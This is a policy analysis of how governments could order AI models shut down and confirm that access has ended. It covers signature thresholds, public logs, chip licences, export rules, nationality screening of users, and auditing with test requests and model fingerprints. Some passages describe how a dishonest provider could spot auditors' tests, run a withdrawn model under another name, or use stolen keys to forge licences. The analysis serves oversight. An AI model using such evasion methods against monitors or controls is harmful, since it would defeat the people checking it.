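Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so the chance of having exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chances of having four or five gives 0.12%. The same calculation with 10% in place of 5% gives a 0.86% chance that at least three holders are unreachable.

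| Signatures needed | Chance of a false stop | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One key, held by one person | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures is better than relying on a single key, both for blocking forged orders and for letting real ones through. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible, but a real order would fail about two times in five. The choice between requiring two signatures and requiring three depends on how often a real stop is needed and how often attackers try to forge one. A real stop may be necessary once in several years, while attackers can try every week. This favours requiring three, unless a missed stop would be far more harmful than a false one.

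All these figures assume that the holders are independent. If all five answer to the same government, it could make them all sign a stop order it has no right to issue. An added 2% chance of that would raise the chance of a false stop under 3 of 5 from 0.12% to about 2.1%, and even requiring all five signatures couldn't bring it below 2%. A government shutdown could also send all five home and make them unreachable. A 5% chance of that would raise the chance of a missed stop under 3 of 5 to nearly 6%.

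The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of Homeland Security issue a stop order alone, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Requiring both of their signatures as well would protect against a stolen key or a hasty secretary, but much less against a determined president, who can dismiss all three.

Key-holders in different countries would be harder to pressure together, but they might honestly disagree about whether to stop a model. The table omits this possibility, covering only theft and absence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that when every party must agree to a new restriction, the party most willing to take risks decides whether it is adopted. Each additional country also tends to slow the decision.

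### A public log, even for secret orders

Someone who steals enough keys can produce an order that passes every check described so far. Website security failed in a similar way in 2011. Browsers rely on certificates, which are signed statements by approved companies about which key belongs to which website. An intruder at one of those companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificates because the signatures were valid, and Google had no list on which it could have spotted the false ones.

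Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add an entry, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Google's Chrome browser has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018. A log's operator hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until a single hash covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this top hash. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the top hash no longer matches the copies that other people have saved. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million.

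A log of stop orders could work the same way if providers refused to obey orders that weren't in it. BIS staff could discover a stolen key by watching the log for orders in the bureau's name that nobody there had issued. Logging would also help when a party needs to show that it did not sign an order. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a party can easily prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds its key. A log can't prove that no unlogged order exists, but providers that follow the rule would ignore such an order.

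A dishonest log operator could show one log to the provider and another to the public, so outsiders have to compare the top hashes they receive. A real order might also fail if the log is offline during an emergency, which is a reason to accept proof from any one of several logs.

Some orders need to stay secret for a while, for instance because they describe a jailbreak. The office can log only a hash of such an order, which doesn't reveal the text. It should add a long random number to the order before hashing it. Otherwise, because official letters are formulaic, an outsider could guess the text by trying likely model names and dates until the hash matched. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the office publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the log.

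If the hash of a published order matches the hash in the log, this proves that the exact text existed by the date of the log entry, and the signature shows whose key signed it. If Commerce had logged a hash on 12 June, the public would have known that evening that an order existed, without relying on Anthropic. Publishing the text could then have settled how widely the order applied.

The hash wouldn't prove that the order was lawful or justified, or even that Commerce had sent that version. An office could log a narrow order and a broad one, send the broad one, and later reveal only the narrow one. Serial numbers and a deadline for revealing every entry would expose the broad order it had left sealed.

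An office could also log a hash of its reasons. If Commerce had logged a hash of the risk evaluation it later cited before sending the June letter, a congressional committee could have read the evaluation in a closed session and confirmed that officials hadn't written it after the letter. The committee would still have had to judge whether the evaluation was any good.

### Chips that need a current licence

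Authentication helps a recipient who intends to obey a real order, but a company or state that runs a model on its own chips can ignore one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building part of the decision into the chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the design, which is called FlexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can block the chip from working.

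One use of this processor is to require an operating licence:

1. The licensing authority signs a licence that states when it expires and which version of the rules the chip must have installed.
2. The chip's operator loads the licence, over the internet or by hand if the chip is offline.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against the public keys it holds, and the expiry date against a secure clock.
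4. If the licence is valid, the chip runs. If it expires and no new one arrives, the processor blocks or restricts the chip.

The authority stops the chip by refusing to renew its licence. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop command. Blocking a licence would only hurt the owner, since the chip stops working without one.

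Stopping chips by letting their licences expire can be slow. With a three-month licence, a chip can keep running for up to three months after the authority decides to stop it, whereas users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. Shorter licences stop chips sooner but give operators more work and create more chances for something to go wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that secrets can't leak out of the data centre by the same route. It also warns against measuring a licence in units of computation unless operators report their usage, because an operator could otherwise secretly leave chips idle and save up running time for later.

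A designer also has to decide what a chip does if its licence fails to arrive for a reason other than refusal, such as a war or a broken computer at the licensing office. A chip that "fails open" keeps running, and one that "fails closed" stops. The chip can't distinguish a lost licence from a refused one, so refusing to renew a licence works as an off-switch only if the chip fails closed, at least for whatever the authority wants to be able to stop.

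Petrie and colleagues propose a compromise, a "baseline ruleset" that would let a chip without a current licence still do some things, such as work in a small group of chips or run a model that the authorities have approved as safe. A hospital could keep summarising records with an approved model even if its data centre could no longer train a new one. But nobody could reliably force owners to fix an error in the baseline, and an approved model might turn out years later to be dangerous.

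### Who would hold the keys

Licences reverse the trade-off in the table, because the signatures keep the chip running. If a licence needs 3 of 5 signatures, there is a 0.86% chance that three holders are unreachable, causing a false stop, and a 0.12% chance that three keys are stolen, letting a chip continue when it should have stopped. If it needs all five, each renewal has a 41% chance of failing on a given day. Early renewal would help a lot, since a holder who is away on Monday may be back on Thursday. If any one signature is enough, a false stop is almost impossible, but a single stolen key can keep a chip running.

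FlexHEG's designers leave the choice of key-holders open, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. For a treaty between major powers, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which certain states or blocs are "approvers", and the manufacturer installs their public keys during assembly. All approvers must sign a change to the rules, so each can veto it. A majority is enough to renew the existing rules, so no single approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Smaller states could act jointly as one approver.

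The report also considers ordinary voting, where a change needs k of n votes. A large country would then worry that the others might agree on rules aimed at its chips, and would want enough votes to block them. The report puts that number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. If a change needs 3 of 5 votes, two refusals still leave the three votes needed to pass it.

Operating licences could follow a more permissive rule that requires a signature from only one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to sign. The same report describes a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power and so has leverage to slow them down. Both arrangements could use the same hardware, but they would give a buyer very different reasons to trust it.

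### What buyers fear

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill to track exported AI chips and prevent them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and claimed that the technology for shutting down Nvidia's chips remotely was already mature.

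Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He compared a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit such a switch, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished built-in kill switches from optional software that the customer controls.

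FlexHEG's supporters have an answer to part of this. Their design would be open for anyone to inspect, and experts could take sample chips apart to check that they matched the design. The mechanism that destroys a chip's secrets after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A shared key arrangement would prevent any one government from stopping the chips on its own. A version that only verifies how chips are used, without enforcing rules, would give governments no new way to switch anything off.

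Publishing the design does little to reassure a buyer in Shanghai if it shows that only the US government can sign the licence. Giving the Chinese government a key would solve this, but if any one major state's signature were enough, China could also license chips that had been smuggled into the country. Export control needs a key that the buyer's government doesn't have, while a treaty between rivals needs keys that neither side controls alone. The supporters mostly have the treaty in mind. Petrie and colleagues write that their whole proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to believe this.

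### The technology and the Chip Security Act

In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEGs as conceptual and recommended developing offline licences in parallel rather than waiting for the full system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a $10 million to $100 million programme to build a working version. It estimates that an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready for use in one to three years, and that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

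Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were fairly optimistic about one version of chip licensing, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. In a related system, a chip reports its own location and signs the reports with a private key. They pointed out that anyone who extracted this key could fake the location. A licensing scheme is also vulnerable to theft of the authority's signing keys, which would let the thief issue valid licences to every chip that accepted them.

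The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is much more modest. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad, to keep them out of countries such as China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted site inspections, certificates from American companies or "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's distance from a trusted server by how quickly it replies. These measures would show where a chip is but not disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

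The industry's objections have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports what chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. It isn't a kill switch, but for those companies it is no longer the optional software that Reber had defended.

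Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Foster plans to return to his original idea next year with a bill requiring every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Congress would then have to decide who signs the licences and what a chip may still do when one doesn't arrive.

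## Identifying the users whom a stop covers

A provider that has to cut off only foreigners, or only companies with Chinese owners, needs to know each user's nationality or ownership, which it may never have asked for. It can mistakenly leave a forbidden user connected or shut out a permitted one. In June 2026 Anthropic avoided the first mistake by closing both models to everyone, which shut out every permitted user.

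### Evidence for each attribute

| What the order names | Usual evidence | What it shows | Cost in privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address | Where the connection seems to come from | Low, since services record it anyway | Users behind a relay or an office network appear to be elsewhere |
| Residence | Payment details, residence permit or household bill | The country of the card's bank, or an address on a certain date | Moderate to high | People move, and some hold foreign cards |
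| Nationality | Passport | One citizenship | High | Some people have two citizenships, and many have no passport |
| Employer | Work email address, or confirmation from the company | A link to an organisation | Moderate | Contractors may have no company address, and former staff may keep theirs |
| Ownership | Company registers and declarations | The registered owners | Low for ordinary users, higher for owners | Real owners can stand behind layers of other companies |

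A network address doesn't reliably show a user's location. Every request arrives with an address that databases can match to a country, but the address belongs to the last machine that forwarded the request, which may be in a different country from the user. Payment details don't always reveal the user's country either. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Anthropic began closing Russian users' accounts in large numbers on 1 October. Some of those users had connected from the same foreign address for more than a year, and some had paid with foreign cards. In its notices, Anthropic mentioned suspicious signals but didn't list them.

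Even a correct location does not reliably indicate a user's nationality. A location check meant to admit only Americans would admit a French tourist in New York and block an American in Paris.

A passport is better evidence, but roughly half of Americans don't have a valid one. Relying on passports may also lead a provider to misclassify people under US export rules, which don't count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. If an order barred foreign persons from using a model, an Indian engineer with a green card could therefore still use it, but the provider would need to see the green card as well as the passport.

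Whether one company counts as owning another can depend on how ownership is calculated. Suppose a Shanghai group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up there. Multiplying the shares gives the group 36% of the start-up, less than half. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) describes a BIS rule that traces ownership one company at a time. If a restricted company owned at least half of another company, that company became restricted too, and the same test then applied to the companies it owned. An exporter that couldn't establish who owned a customer had to apply for a licence. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November.

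The start-up could plausibly argue that Anthropic's own 50% rule, which counts shares held "directly or indirectly", lets it in.

### What providers ask for

Anthropic may ask a user for an original government photo ID and a live selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. It accepts driving licences as well as passports, so it doesn't always learn a user's nationality. Someone verifying a business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. These details identify the company but not its owners, whom Anthropic would have to look up elsewhere.

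Most users don't face this check. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described it in June as a way for a small subset of users with flagged accounts to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). According to the help page, requests may also appear when someone opens certain features or during routine checks. The privacy policy that introduced the biometric checks applies only to consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026).

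OpenAI started earlier with developers. Since April 2025, organisations have had to verify themselves with a physical ID to use its advanced models through the developer interface, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. In June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for a document and a live selfie video.

A provider that checks a user's identity with a passport also sees their nationality, and users can't tell how the provider uses that information. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic closed the user's account immediately after they verified it with a Russian passport, although Claude is available in New Zealand. Russians in Armenia and other countries reported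 similar closures.

*Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed by 30 October that nationality was the reason for the account closures. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that under the updated policy, in force since 12 November, access depends on a user's location and a company's ownership. It also found that some people with Chinese passports lost their accounts after verification while others kept them, which is evidence against a simple passport ban. The closures are weak evidence about the role of nationality in any case, because Anthropic often sends identity checks to accounts with suspicious activity, some of which it might have closed anyway.

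The checks also create a store of sensitive data. Anthropic's identity-checking contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can open them when they review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Persona data turned up among roughly 2,500 accessible files in an earlier security incident, though it is unclear how sensitive the files were. Illinois treats facial geometry as biometric data and fines companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation if they collect it without proper consent. A nationality check would extend the privacy risk to citizens whom the order was never meant to affect, since they would have to hand over their documents to keep their access.

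### Customers' staff and the provider's own

Many users have no account with the provider. Suppose a bank in Chicago builds Claude into a tool that 20,000 of its workers use, including contractors in Manila. The bank's server sends every request to Anthropic with the bank's API key. Anthropic could verify the bank and the person who signed up for it, and still know nothing about the contractor who typed the question.

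The bank would therefore have to identify which of its users the stop covers. Greenberg Traurig's note on the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises customers to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach the models, directly or through other software. That software includes automated agents and programs that switch automatically to a provider's newest model. The note also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the old one. These records would help the provider show that it had acted responsibly, but the provider would still be relying on the bank's word.

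Baker McKenzie also gives customers a commercial reason to prepare. If a provider could keep serving US nationals who work for US companies, a company that already knew which employees qualified could keep those employees working.

A provider knows much more about its own employees, because American employers must check every new hire's right to work. The R Street Institute points out that a company can't use location to exclude a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office, but the company could disable the engineer's login. Being foreign-born is also the wrong test, since the engineer may have become an American citizen. It is harder to stop colleagues from sharing screens, test results and code. A Canadian engineer without a login might still see the model's answers in a meeting.

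Checking employees also carries a legal risk. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the US Justice Department found that the company had discriminated against non-citizen workers in its export-control checks. The company had required permanent residents to show foreign passports. In late June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the limits on Mythos 5, which spared Anthropic some of these checks. For the approved organisations, Anthropic only had to know who worked there, and each organisation could provide that information.

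### How small error rates add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million accounts, 60 million held by nationals and 40 million by foreigners, and an order bars foreigners from access. The provider's check wrongly passes only 1% of foreigners and blocks only 2% of nationals.

| | Still connected | Cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals | 58.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Foreigners | 400,000 | 39.6 million |

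Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) explains that BIS enforces its lists of restricted companies under strict liability, so a supplier can break the rules without knowing it, and what it knew affects only the size of the penalty. If BIS enforced a nationality order the same way, each of the 400,000 foreigners still connected could be a separate violation, even though they hold fewer than 1% of the remaining accounts.

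Requiring a second check would let fewer foreigners through but wrongly block more nationals. If it had the same error rates as the first and the two erred independently, only 4,000 foreigners would pass both, but nearly 2.4 million nationals would fail at least one. In practice, the second check would stop fewer foreigners than this, because a convincing false document might well fool both checks.

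The provider can compare screening with closing the model to everyone. If each national is worth $10 to it while the order lasts, screening would preserve $588 million in revenue from the 58.8 million nationals still connected, or $1,470 for each of the 400,000 forbidden users. If the provider expects to pay more than that per forbidden user in penalties, closing the model to everyone is cheaper. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The government would be very unlikely to demand the maximum 400,000 times, but even less than 1% of the maximum per user could make screening the more expensive choice.

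A shutdown harms the provider even less if customers can use another of its models in the meantime, as Anthropic's customers could in June. Nobody can check 100 million people in an evening. A provider could close the model to everyone first and let people back in as they pass the check. This would avoid violations during the wait but leave citizens without the model for days or weeks.

The forbidden users who get through are also unlikely to be a random 1%, because a foreign intelligence service will try harder than a student who wants homework help. Inc. Russia reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of training its own models on more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 5,400 fake accounts. Beijing called Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories groundless. If the accusation is right, the most serious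 failures could occur even when the average error rate is low.

### What the November rule asks about customers

BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on its "knowledge" of how much computing power a foreign data centre provides to companies from China and the other restricted places. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

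To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold, as would five racks of a newer model.

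A data-centre operator in Malaysia therefore needs to know where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how much computing power the restricted customers use in total. It may also have to check whom a permitted customer serves, because WilmerHale points out that the rule can apply when such a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a company in a restricted country. The operator has to keep checking after the chips arrive, because its customers may change.

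The control concerns companies, so an operator doesn't have to learn the nationality of every engineer who logs in. It also gives suppliers an incentive to check carefully, because a good record of what they asked and were told can protect them. An order that shut foreigners out of a model could give providers the same incentive by specifying the checks and excusing a provider that carried them out. Some forbidden users would still get through, but the provider would have less reason to shut everyone out.

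### Are nationality checks unworkable?

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the place where its owner keeps it, but a hosted model has no stock to count or site to visit. Users register with little more than an email address, a VPN can disguise their location, and nothing stops an American from forwarding an answer to a foreigner. The institute rejects comparisons with the arms-export rules known as ITAR, which cover weapons and related technical data, and with customer checks, which banks carry out under a money-laundering law that doesn't apply to AI companies.

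Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's or cloud host's machines, so in that respect the model is easier to control than a chip, which leaves the seller's hands. Users can forward a model's answers, but employees can also forward blueprints, and export law still controls blueprints. Banking law doesn't bind Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic could identify customers as banks do. Export rules also have their own know-your-customer guidance, which the November rule builds on.

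The comparison with banks and exporters supports screening new customers for named parties much better than it supports identifying non-Americans among existing users. Banks usually verify customers before opening an account, and both banks and exporters mainly look for particular people and companies. Two of BIS's lists named just over 3,000 entities in 2025, according to Mondaq. The June order covered nearly everyone except Americans, and Anthropic's accounts were already open. An exporter selling hundreds of advanced chips can also justify spending weeks investigating one buyer, which would make no sense for a $20 subscription.

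The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* raises a different objection: officials would struggle to separate dangerous cybersecurity work from the routine kind, whereas banks have a clear trigger for some duties, such as reporting cash transactions above $10,000. This is a good argument against checks based on what customers do. It is weaker against a nationality rule, where the legal line is fairly clear and the difficulty is getting evidence of a user's nationality. Cato accepts that customer checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems, when there are few users and each has a reason to cooperate.

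R Street is right about an order that arrives on a Friday evening and covers every foreigner. With notice, a defined list of evidence and some tolerance for honest mistakes, a provider could screen companies and named organisations reasonably well. It might also be able to sort the users of a mass consumer service by nationality, but only if the government accepted errors and citizens accepted document checks.

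### Testing the checks without seeing the users

An outside auditor could begin by recruiting volunteers whose nationality it has already confirmed and asking them to try to use the model from ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise as tests. The auditor doesn't see any other user's identity. If none of 300 foreign volunteers gets through, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the check passes fewer than 1% of similar people. To show a rate below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 volunteers.

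Tests with volunteers who answer honestly reveal the check's ordinary mistakes, but not how well it works against deception. To measure that, the auditor could, with the provider's permission, hire a specialist team to try to get past the check, and publish the team's success rate without its methods.

The auditor should also sample real decisions. The provider would first publish a hash of its complete list of decisions, so that it couldn't later remove embarrassing cases without detection. The auditor would then choose accounts at random, and an independent document examiner would re-check the evidence behind each decision. The examiner would replace names with random codes and report only "permitted", "forbidden" or "unclear". In the invented example, a sample of 3,000 accounts still connected would include about 20 foreigners, and a sample of 3,000 accounts the provider had cut off would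 include about 88 nationals. The auditor should sample both groups because a provider can reduce the number of foreigners still connected by blocking more people.

The examiner would still see the sampled documents, and a forgery that fooled the provider might fool the examiner too. If the provider had checked only a network address, there would be no document to examine, and the examiner would have to contact the user, who might not answer.

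Digital credentials could reduce how much personal information anyone needs to see. A government would sign a statement that the holder is a citizen or permanent resident, and the holder's phone would prove to the provider that it had such a statement without revealing a name. The auditor could then test whether the provider's software refused requests without a valid proof. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, designed to let people share one fact about themselves without revealing others. Anthropic doesn't currently accept digital or mobile IDs, according to its help page. Even if it did, someone could lend their phone to a friend, so the auditor would need to test how often the provider detected this.

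## Proving that access has stopped

Access to a model has stopped only if no account, cloud region, reseller or private machine still gets answers from it. Each failed request adds a little support for that claim, but no number of them can prove it. On the night of 12 June 2026, a single answer from Fable 5 anywhere in the world would have shown that Anthropic's shutdown was incomplete.

The claim also needs a scope and a time. "No customer can reach Fable 5" and "nobody is running Fable 5" require different evidence, and a model that is off at noon may be back on by evening. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest for a dishonest provider to fake.

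| Evidence | What the verifier receives | What it can rule out | What the verifier must trust | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | A statement or status page | Very little | The provider | Almost none |
| Outside test requests | Errors or answers | Widespread public access | That the provider can't recognise the tests | Almost none |
| Cloud hosts' confirmations | A dated statement from each host | Access through those hosts | The hosts and their records | Commercial details |
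| Audited logs | Records of requests and the models that answered them | Recorded use after the stop | That the logs are complete | Customers' identities, perhaps their questions |
| Attestation | Signed statements from chips about their software | Use of the model on the chips that report | The chips' makers and the secrecy of the chips' keys | Details of the provider's software |
| Network and power monitoring | Samples of traffic, measurements of electricity | Large undeclared use in a known data centre | The sensors and whoever installed them | Traffic, which may include users' data |
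| Re-running recorded computation | Recorded questions, answers and weights, inside a secured cluster | False records of what the chips computed | The secured cluster and the list of chips | The weights and users' data |

Re-running recorded computation provides strong evidence about one data centre, but a verifier still needs the weaker methods. For example, a test request costing a few cents might reveal that a reseller on another continent still offers the model, which re-running the computation would not.

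### What 300 failed requests show

An access point here means one combination of account, region and route to the model. If a fraction f of access points still serves the model, a test at a random access point misses it with probability 1 − f. Then n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so at least one finds the model with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of access points were still open (f = 1%), the chance that all 300 tests (n = 300) missed them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tests would therefore find at least one open access point about 95% of the time. That figure is the chance of detecting this level of access, not the chance that access has ended.

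Detecting smaller leaks takes many more tests. For a 95% chance of detection, a verifier needs roughly 3/f tests, where f is the fraction of access points still open. That is about 3,000 tests if one access point in a thousand is open and 3 million if one in a million is. With only 300 tests, a leak of one in a thousand would go undetected about three times out of four. At a provider with 100 million accounts, a leak of that size could leave 100,000 people still using the model.

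The tests also have to be random and independent. Sending 300 requests from one account in Berlin is closer to running one test than 300, because the same block would stop them all. The tests need to cover different routes too, since only one of the routes Classmethod tried on 1 July reached Fable 5.

The formula fails if the provider can recognise the tester. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, warn that a dishonest provider might recognise tests by their wording or internet addresses, though they think this may be difficult. Suppose the provider recognises 90% of tests and makes them fail. The chance that a test finds the model falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 tests have only a 26% chance of finding it. If the provider recognises every test, no number of tests will find the model.

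A verifier can reduce this risk by asking ordinary questions through ordinary customers' accounts that existed before the stop. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to use prompts that a provider can't distinguish from normal traffic.

Outside customers can't test private access, however well they disguise their requests, because those requests can't reach a ministry's own connection to the model or the internal machines where the provider's researchers run it. Baker and colleagues give disinformation, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of large-scale uses that tests of public products would miss. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an auditor could use the accounts of a developer's employees to see whether the model behind them changes. This would extend outside testing into the company, but only if the company or an employee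 cooperated.

### The same model under another name

If every request for "Fable 5" fails, the verifier knows only that the name no longer works. The provider or a reseller could still be serving the model under another name. Classmethod found that asking the model its name helps little.

Researchers have built better identity tests to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheap one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by the facts it only just knows. Most strong models know common facts, and a model's answers to very obscure questions vary from one attempt to the next. In between are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. The test has three stages:

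1. The auditor collects such questions, all with numerical answers, through the model's official service and keeps those that it answers consistently.
2. The auditor asks them again to measure how often the model disagrees with its own earlier answers.
3. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect service and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones.

Suppose there are 200 questions and the model's answer to a repeated question changes at most 15% of the time. The genuine model's answers should then differ on about 30 questions or fewer, while another model's might easily differ on 80. Forty or more differences would be unlikely by chance if the model were genuine, so the auditor would conclude that the service differs from the original.

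Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial services. It detected all 155 substitutions that they considered economically relevant and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Once the auditor has the stored answers, a check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. They also tested 28 services on six platforms and found seven whose answers didn't fit the models they claimed to offer.

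A dishonest service may substitute another model for only some requests. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' method caught this 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to the substitute. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports using a few hundred queries to detect substitution when it affected 10% of requests. Its method also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, which matters because honest companies can run the same model in different ways.

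A verifier checking a stop worries that a powerful withdrawn model is answering under the name of a weaker, permitted one, the reverse of the substitution that cheats a customer. Fang and colleagues left such upgrades out of their 155 pairs because a reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for. Their success rate therefore doesn't cover this case, although the method could plausibly be adapted. The verifier would compare the service's answers with stored answers from the permitted model. A clear mismatch would show that something had changed, though the cause might be innocent, such as an update to the permitted model. A close match with the withdrawn model would suggest that the service was running it.

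The verifier must collect the model's answers before access stops, because the official service will no longer be available afterward. For Fable 5, there were about three days to do this. The rank-based test is even harder to use on a closed model, because it needs a reference copy that the auditor can run freely. A regulator planning to use these methods would benefit from recording every major model's answers at launch.

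Closely related models may also be hard to tell apart. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they probably store almost the same facts. In late June, when Commerce had cleared only Mythos 5 to return, a test of factual recall might not have shown which of the two was answering.

### Confirmations and logs

AWS's notice in June didn't confirm that it had finished revoking access. A useful confirmation would name the model, every region and route, the time of the last answer and any customers the host had exempted. It would be better evidence than the provider's own statement because a second company would also have to lie or make a mistake for the claim to be false. Amazon and Anthropic may not be fully independent, though, since Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. The verifier also needs a complete list of hosts and resellers, since each can vouch only for its own machines.

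Logs can provide more evidence than a provider's confirmation that access has stopped. If the provider records the time, account, model version and server for each request, an auditor can search for any use of the withdrawn model after the cut-off. Publishing a hash of the log would expose later deletions, but not entries the provider never recorded.

The auditor can look for omissions by sending requests from accounts that the provider doesn't know are tests, and checking that they all appear in the log. If the log omitted 5% of requests at random, 59 test requests would have a 95% chance of revealing an omission. A provider that left out only its private users' requests would pass this check. To catch that, the auditor would have to compare the log with something the provider can't easily edit, such as a cloud host's bills or the total work its chips have done.

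Scher and Thiergart consider a simple register in which data centres record roughly what their chips were doing. They think an operator could probably falsify it, because nobody repeats the work to check the entries.

### Evidence from the machines

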